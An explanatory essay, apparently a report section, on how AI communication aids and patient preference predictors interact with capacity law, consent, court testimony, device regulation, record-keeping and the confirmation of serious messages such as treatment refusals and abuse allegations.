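In October 2025, Ahmad, of the University of Washington and Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, wrote that no one had yet used an AI surrogate in clinical practice. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* confirmed this with other researchers and reported that he was taking the first steps towards a pilot at a US medical facility. Emily Moin, a physician, warned against relying too heavily on AI surrogates for such decisions, according to This Week Health's *Physicians Debate Use of Digital "Clones" to Assist With Medical Decisions* (2025). As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on their detailed prototype and had not formally tested it.

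Intensive care will be a difficult place to start using these systems. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which uses neurological intensive care as its example, argues that existing designs neglect the setting, the passage of time and the patient's relationships. After a severe brain injury, the likely outcome can change from day to day, and so can the choice a patient would make. If a prediction made on Monday assumed a good recovery and a scan on Thursday shows that recovery is unlikely, the system should no longer display Monday's prediction.

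A pilot study could first test a prediction program without influencing anyone's care. The hospital would ask patients who are awake, such as those waiting for major heart surgery, to take part. The program would predict their choices from earlier records. The team would keep the predictions hidden while a nurse separately asked the patients what they would choose and their relatives what they thought the patient would choose. The team would then compare how accurately the program and the relatives predicted the patients' answers, and report separate results for patients who wanted what most others refused.

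## Authority, consent and records

A predictor that did well in such a pilot would give Maurice's doctors evidence of what he probably wanted, but someone with legal authority would still have to decide whether to refuse a ventilator on his behalf.

The sentence "I don't want the operation" can have different legal effects. If a patient with capacity chose it, it is her refusal, and the surgeon has to respect it however much software helped with the wording. If she lacks capacity, or nobody can establish that she chose it, it is evidence of her wishes for someone else to weigh. If a program wrote it from her old emails, the emails are the evidence and the sentence is only an inference from them. If a relative or doctor decides for her, the decision is theirs, and the record should give their name and reasons rather than a statement in her voice, which would hide who decided.

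### Best interests in England and Wales

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people who lack capacity. Because the Act covers such a wide range of decisions, it leaves "best interests" undefined, as *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Commentary on Sections* (2005) explains. Instead, whoever decides has to follow certain steps:

- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when;
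- encourage the person to take part in the decision as fully as possible;
- consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence their choice;
- consult, where practicable and appropriate, anyone the person has named, their carers, and anyone whom the person or a court has appointed to decide for them.

The person's wishes count but are not decisive. The Act also leaves open the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, because it lists both past and present wishes. It singles out written statements made while the person had capacity, so Maurice's 2012 email about care homes would deserve particular attention. His recent answers with the picture cards would too, as present wishes.

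A prediction can at most help the decision-maker work out which values would have influenced Maurice, because it is neither a wish nor a statement. Weissglass and colleagues propose roughly this role, so their idea fits English law fairly easily. Someone complies with section 4 if they follow the steps and reasonably believe that the decision is in the person's best interests, but a doctor who relied on a predictor alone would not have followed the steps.

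### The UN disability convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning the right to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this as ruling out the English approach of removing someone's right to decide because they cannot understand or weigh information. The committee objects partly because such tests presume that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind.

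The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to stop making decisions for disabled people and instead support them in making their own, including by helping them communicate and recognizing unconventional ways of expressing a choice. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it says decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests. It still held this position in 2025, when it urged North Korea to abolish guardianship and all substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). The committee's general comments do not bind national courts, and England still uses the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

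Paul Skowron, of York Law School, argues against equating the "best" interpretation of a person's will with the "true" one, meaning the one that represents it most accurately. If he is right, accuracy would not be enough to make a preference predictor the interpreter. It would also matter how people reached the interpretation, for example whether anyone had tried to ask Maurice.

The committee also requires protection against undue influence, which it associates with fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation by a supporter. Software that offers Ruth four answers that all mean "yes" could unintentionally steer her just as effectively. Safeguards for supported decisions should therefore cover a device's suggestions as well as the behaviour of the people around it.

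### A model law for US states

In the United States, each state makes its own law on medical decisions. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) is a model for states to adopt. Utah has adopted a version, and one section of it, the Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under the model law, a person can have capacity even if they need "technological assistance" to communicate a decision. An electronic symbol can be a signature if the person intends to adopt the document. A tap on "accept" could therefore count as a signature if the person understood the text, but not if they simply press any button that lights up.

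A surrogate must follow the person's instructions and known wishes. If these are unknown and not "reasonably ascertainable", the surrogate decides in the person's best interest, giving primary consideration to what the person is expressing now, with or without words. The "reasonably ascertainable" standard could become more demanding as software improves. If a program can find every email in which a man mentioned life support, a court might one day expect his daughter, as his surrogate, to have searched for them.

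People without capacity keep some control under the model law. They can stop a particular relative from becoming their default surrogate, who makes decisions for them if they haven't appointed anyone, by clearly communicating this, even with a gesture. Before a surrogate's decision takes effect, the clinician should, if possible, tell the patient what the decision is and who made it. According to the commission's comments, a surrogate without express authority generally cannot place a person who objects in a nursing home for longer than a set period (100 days is suggested), unless the person is terminally ill or has no reasonable alternative.

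### Can software be a surrogate?

None of these frameworks allows software to be a surrogate. Under the Uniform Law Commission's model, an agent (someone the patient appoints) or a default surrogate must be an "individual", meaning an adult or a legally independent minor. A court-appointed guardian can be an organisation, but a program is not a legal entity. A Nebraska statute reproduced by Counsel Stack defines an agent as "a natural person". The English Act likewise lets only adult humans make health decisions as attorneys, whom the patient appoints, or deputies, whom a court appoints.

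Some ethicists want to reconsider the role of AI in decisions for patients who have no relatives or friends. Medical Futility's *Robot Surrogates* (2026), a conference abstract, points out that strangers may decide for these patients, whether a hospital committee, a single doctor or a public guardian. It asks whether a program should guide the decision-maker, set a default choice or make the decision.

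Letting a program guide a decision is compatible with current law. Letting it set a default is risky because a busy committee may rarely overturn one. Letting it decide would require new law and would leave nobody to hold responsible. A human surrogate under the model law owes the patient loyalty and reasonable care, and a court can remove one who fails in those duties.

### Assisted testimony in court

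English courts allow witnesses to give evidence through communication devices and leave juries to judge its reliability. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Watts* (2010), a care worker challenged his convictions for sexually touching women with severe disabilities at a residential home. One woman, identified as JR, had answered police questions by pressing a switch with her head as a cursor moved across a grid of pictures. Another, JB, had looked up for "yes" and sideways for "no", and the home's service manager had interpreted her movements.

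JR's first interview lasted 81 minutes. After about 40 minutes, her answers deteriorated and she began to name other staff almost at random. She later accused a second man, whose alibi showed the accusation was false. Before the trial, an expert added "I don't know", "I don't understand" and "not true" to her device and moved "yes" and "no" apart. JB could answer only yes or no, and a psychologist agreed she was highly suggestible.

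The jury acquitted the worker of the more serious charges and convicted him only of touching without penetration, which resembled what a volunteer had seen him do to another resident. The appeal judges upheld the convictions but cut his sentence from 12½ years to four. They distinguished a witness's competence, the ability to understand questions and give understandable answers, from the reliability of those answers. A later ruling concerned a judge who had assessed competence by the court's difficulty communicating with a witness instead of by the witness's own abilities. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's note *R v F* (2013) reports that this was the wrong test.

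The judges in the *Watts* appeal could check the interpreting because the interviews were filmed. The defence pointed to 28 occasions when the service manager asked JB to confirm or clarify an answer and she answered yes. The judges watched these exchanges and found none where he had clearly turned a "no" into a "yes". They also remarked that their own summary made JR's evidence sound smooth, whereas the film showed a slow process that was almost painful to watch. The trial judge had given the jury full transcripts instead of a summary. An AI aid that turns two presses of a switch into a sentence smooths every message in the same way, and a jury could not tell what the person had entered without a record of the presses.

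In Counsel magazine, a barrister describes another trial in which an intermediary with 30 years' experience explained to the jury how the witnesses' speech devices worked before the witnesses gave evidence. If a device contains a language model, the jury would also need to know which words the model supplies. Switching the model off for the testimony would be simpler.

Facilitated communication (FC) has met more resistance. In *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield* (2017), the appeal that won Anna Stubblefield a new trial, she did not dispute the trial judge's ruling that FC was too unreliable to be a scientifically recognised method. The main issue was an assessment of D.J. by Rosemary Crossley, who devised FC but testified that she gave no physical support during the questions she scored. She reported that D.J. answered 43 of 45 correctly, which someone guessing would almost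 never do, even with two options per question.

However, Crossley held the device while D.J. answered because she had no stand of the right height. After watching the 12 hours of film, the trial judge suspected that D.J. had hit whichever button was near his hand before she pulled the device away, and kept the assessment from the jury. The appeal judges held that the jury should have decided whether the assessment was convincing. A fixed stand and a helper who did not know the answers would have prevented much of this dispute.

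### Rules for AI evidence and devices

US federal courts have no specific rule on AI output, but a judicial committee has drafted one, Rule 707. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the latest version. Anyone who offered AI output as evidence without an expert witness would have to show that it came from sufficient data and reliable methods, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain the system. They would also have to notify the other side. In May 2026 the committee chose to study the draft further instead of advancing it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now moving towards shelving the project.

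In an abstract posted by Solum (2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules cope with experts who use AI but leave a gap when ordinary witnesses describe its output. A nurse's testimony about what a patient's app produced could fall into this gap. The draft rule might not close it, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human. A prediction of a patient's wishes might qualify, but a sentence that the app presents as the patient's own probably would not.

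Device regulation does little to establish who wrote a message. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes speech-generating devices as powered communication systems, which makers can normally sell without prior review. This exemption does not cover devices that use a fundamentally different technology, so it may no longer apply if a maker adds a language model. Regulators scrutinize implants much more closely, and Harrell uses his in a clinical trial. Software that advises doctors can fall outside device law if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice, but this exclusion does not cover software that advises patients or relatives. The same predictor might therefore avoid review when it advises Maurice's doctor but not when it advises Helen.

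The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to mark generated text and audio. Tools that assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter what the user entered, are exempt from the marking duty. Word prediction is probably exempt, but a tool that builds a whole sentence from two key presses probably is not. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's requirements, especially those for high-risk systems, so buyers should check which dates now apply.

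### Consent while the person can still decide

Someone with early ALS or dementia can answer in advance questions that relatives would otherwise have to guess at. In England, section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 singles out written statements that a person made while they had capacity, and the decision-maker should normally consult anyone named in them. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats advance planning as a form of support and says the person should choose when the plan takes effect.

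The document should cover:

- **Data:** which messages, recordings and medical records the system may learn from, who may see them, and when to delete them, including after the person's death.
- **Topics:** for example, "It may chat about football and order my food. It may not discuss my marriage, my money or my treatment."
- **Background information:** who may edit the profile the system works from. Each change should carry a date and a name, so that a social worker can see that Helen wrote Maurice's.
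- **Switching off:** the signal that means "stop", who must act on it if the person cannot reach the switch, and how the person will communicate without the AI.

Permission for one use does not extend to others. A woman who lets a company train a model to finish her sentences has not agreed that, if she is unconscious, a hospital may use it to predict whether she would want CPR. If she wants such predictions to influence her care, she should say so separately.

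The document cannot cover every situation, and a person may come to dislike a system they once welcomed. The model US law lets people without capacity reject a surrogate with a gesture, so it would be odd if they could not reject an app as easily. If Maurice keeps pushing the tablet away, his carers should put it aside and find out why, whatever he signed two years earlier.

### What to keep

The record of a message should let someone who was not there work out how the person produced it. In this invented entry, Amir's aid failed the picture test, and he is using a new setting that offers three sentences for each pair of words.

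| What the log keeps | Entry |
|---|---|
| The question | "How are you this morning?" |
| The raw signal | Switch presses selecting "leg" and "bad" |
| The suggestions | "My leg is bad today"; "I had a bad night because of my leg"; "My bad leg is better" |
| The final message | "I had a bad night because of my leg" |
| Who was present | A nurse and Amir's brother |
| The system | Model version, settings and date of the last profile change |

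A doctor who saw only the final message might prescribe something to help Amir sleep. The log shows that Amir chose "leg" and "bad", and that the software added the reference to night. For an implant, the equivalent of the switch presses is the recorded brain activity, or at least the probability of each speech sound before the language model processed it.

Listeners need less detail, and in ordinary conversation one explanation is enough, such as "I choose the key words and the software writes the sentence". When the person is consenting or making an accusation, the screen should show the words they entered beside the finished sentence. Disclosing the software's role may lead some listeners to dismiss everything the person communicates, so the disclosure should also make clear what the person contributed. Clinicians can now get training in how to look for signs that a user's agency is intact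 or compromised, which was taught in a session at a Closing the Gap (2026) event in October.

The log should also name who will repeat the picture test after a model update or a change in the person's health. Ten trials in which the software has the wrong picture would be enough, with seven correct answers needed to pass. Someone who guessed but always avoided the software's picture would pass about 2% of the time, while someone whose own answer gets through in 80% of trials would pass 88% of the time. Until the person passes, carers should treat serious messages as unconfirmed.

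### Matching confirmation to the stakes

How much confirmation a message needs depends on what others intend to do in response. A report of pain is enough reason to examine someone but not to operate on them.

| Message | What to do at once | What to confirm before going further | If nobody can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like a coffee" | Bring the coffee | Nothing | See whether the person drinks it, and offer something else |
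| "My leg hurts" | Examine the leg and ask the person to point, or answer yes or no, with the AI off | Where and how bad the pain is, before giving strong drugs or operating | Go by the examination, facial expression and response to a mild painkiller |
| "He hurt me" | Make the person safe, report it and preserve the log | Who and what, with the AI off and a neutral questioner, before anyone treats the accused as guilty | Keep up protection that does not depend on guilt, and look for other evidence |
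| "Stop the treatment" | Pause if a pause is safe | Authorship and capacity, before treating it as a refusal | Treat it as evidence of the person's wishes, and have the lawful decision-maker decide |

Suppose Ruth has had her feeding tube for two months when a chest infection leaves her drowsy, and her device produces "no more tube". Staff can stop the feed for a few hours while her therapist turns off its suggestions, asks her again and checks her capacity. If Ruth has capacity and confirms the message, she has refused. If she lacks capacity, the doctors have to weigh what she seems to want now alongside the message she spelled out earlier, "try 3 months then stop if no better".

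When treatment cannot wait and nobody can confirm a refusal, doctors should generally treat, because they can stop later, unless the patient has made a valid advance decision refusing the treatment. In England, an advance decision refusing life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Another person may sign in the patient's presence and at their direction, so someone who can move only their eyes can still make one. They should compose it with the AI system's suggestions turned off and have the session filmed.

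### When nobody can confirm an allegation

Joan, who usually got her own answer through in the picture test, selects "Mark", the name of one of her carers, and "hurt". Her aid produces "Mark hurt me". Joan could mean that Mark injured her, that he has injured himself, or that she is in pain and wants him.

The carer who hears this should ask only whether Joan is hurt now and whether she needs help. Joan answers mostly yes or no, so repeated questions could suggest details to her. The manager should report the message to the police or the local adult safeguarding team that day, including the fact that the software supplied the word "me". Mark should work elsewhere in the meantime, and the manager should tell colleagues only that the rota has changed. This protects Joan with little harm to Mark if the allegation is false.

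A trained interviewer should then question Joan with the AI off and a camera running. The interviewer can begin with an open choice of subjects and show photographs of all the staff, including people who were away that day. Joan needs ways to answer "I don't know" and "something else", and the session should end well before she tires. Investigators should also check for injuries, study the rota and talk to other residents. Even if Joan clearly confirms that she meant Mark, this shows only that the accusation is hers. JR made her own accusations in the *Watts* case, and at least one was false.

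If Joan cannot confirm the message, the record should describe it as "unconfirmed", because no one would know that it was false or that she had withdrawn it. Two carers can attend when she washes and dresses, a nurse can check her regularly for injuries, and someone from outside the home can visit. The team should set a date for another attempt, perhaps with a different switch, since the method without AI may be too hard for her.

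Protecting a child is much more disruptive when the accused is a parent. The authorities took Betsy Wheaton from her family because of messages that her facilitator had unknowingly written. If there is no sign of immediate danger, a trusted adult could stay in the home while investigators test, within days, who is writing the messages. If there are injuries or other evidence of danger, investigators should separate the child from the accused first and test afterwards.

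### Privacy and delay

A log detailed enough to support Joan's account would also record her gossip and complaints about the food. Weinberg stopped swearing and gossiping when his own app recorded him, so a permanent log could change what people are willing to talk about. A reasonable default is for the device to delete ordinary conversation after a week and keep an entry longer only if the person asks, or if a serious message triggers the escalation rule. People with capacity should also be able to talk without any recording, if they accept that nobody can check those messages later.

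Carers should not browse the log, and nobody it might incriminate should be able to erase it. One solution is to store an encrypted copy outside the home and let a named relative or advocate release it to investigators. The person the system speaks for should choose that relative or advocate while they still can.

Confirmation also takes time from people who have little to spare. If Joan sends 60 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to confirm, confirming them all would take half an hour, while confirming only the three serious ones would take a minute and a half. People can also ignore an unwelcome message by delaying its confirmation, so the log should record when each serious message arrived, who was responsible for confirming it and how long Joan waited for a response.
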